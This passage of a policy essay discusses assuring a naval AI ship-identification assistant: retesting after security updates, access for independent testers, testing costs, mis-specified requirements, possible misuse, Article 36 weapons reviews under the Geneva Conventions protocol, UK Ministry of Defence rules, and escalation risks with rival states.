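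Security updates create a different problem, because each one makes the previous test results less relevant. The UK Ministry of Defence wants teams to keep strengthening their systems, but its rules call for repeating the old tests after each update to the AI. It acknowledges that in rapid release cycles, developers plan and write the next version while others test the last one. If a full test of the assistant takes ten days and a security repair arrives every seven, the headquarters will never run a fully tested version.

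Engineers can ease this by keeping the model separate from the software around it. Repairs that do not touch the model get a short automatic test overnight, and changes to the model get the full test. The short test will miss some faults, for instance when a repair delays radar messages and the model reacts badly to the delay. If each weekly repair has a 0.5% chance of introducing such a fault, the chance of at least one in a year is about 23%. The navy may reasonably accept this risk, because leaving a known security hole open is dangerous too, but it should still run the full test every few months.

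Outside testers want much of the access that security engineers try to deny to thieves. An adversarial search might need 100,000 queries, which would take 100 days if the system accepted only 1,000 a day. The navy can give cleared testers an unrestricted copy in a secure laboratory and test the query limit separately on the live system. But few people have both the clearance and the skills, so the testers will represent fewer kinds of attackers. The copy may also differ from the fielded system, and it gives thieves another place to steal the system from.

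Independent testing also takes time and money. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) include technical assurance among the costs budgets must cover. Buyers can save time by bringing in independent testers early, letting several offices use the same evidence, and reserving the most thorough reviews for high-risk uses. However, testers who work beside developers for months may become reluctant to fail the developers' product. Shared evidence can also mislead every office at once, as the corrupted feed misled both navies. For high-risk systems, at least one reviewer should collect some new data.

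### What no practice supplies

Testing, information sharing and security by design can all succeed and still leave the navy with the wrong system. Suppose the danger in the strait comes from fishing boats that carry soldiers. The assistant names each boat correctly, nobody tampers with it, and every user knows its error rate. Officers still relax when they see the name of a familiar fishing boat. The navy had specified a system that identifies ships, but the commander needed to know what the ships were doing.

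Testing with real users may reveal such a mistake, but only if the users or testers think to include an armed fishing boat. SIPRI's first requirement is to ask, before testing, whether the force needs the system, but the answer still depends on how well the commanders understand the threat.

A well-assured system can also serve a bad purpose. A government might use the assistant to find boats carrying refugees, then force the refugees back to a country where they face torture. The assistant would be working within its operating envelope, and better testing and security would only make it more effective.

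The main legal check before a force adopts new weapons would probably not prevent this. Under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, member states must determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Goussac and Boulanin point out that the protocol does not define these terms and that some military AI may fall outside them. A tool for identifying ships could well do so. Even a thorough review before purchase cannot control what a later government orders.

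The British rules focus on how a system works. The ministry says compliance does not depend on what a system does, and it has no list of acceptable and unacceptable systems. It does, though, require a new check of human control and responsibility when the context of use changes. This check identifies who must answer for a decision, but it does not ensure that the decision is good. A supplier's terms might forbid a bad use, but Hogan Lovells warn that such limits can clash with operational needs. The limits also give a company a say in decisions that voters expect their government to make. Dealing with bad uses is up to courts, legislators, and officers who are willing to refuse an unlawful order.

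An encounter between states can also go wrong when every system works as intended. Suppose the navy sends a patrol boat to look at each unidentified contact. When the navy disconnects the corrupted feed, visits rise from 80 to 320 for every 400 ships. A rival government sees four times as many of its ships being approached and may suspect that a blockade is beginning. The navy cannot test the rival's software or predict how its leaders will react. It could explain the extra patrols, but the rival would then learn that the navy can no longer identify most of the ships in the strait.
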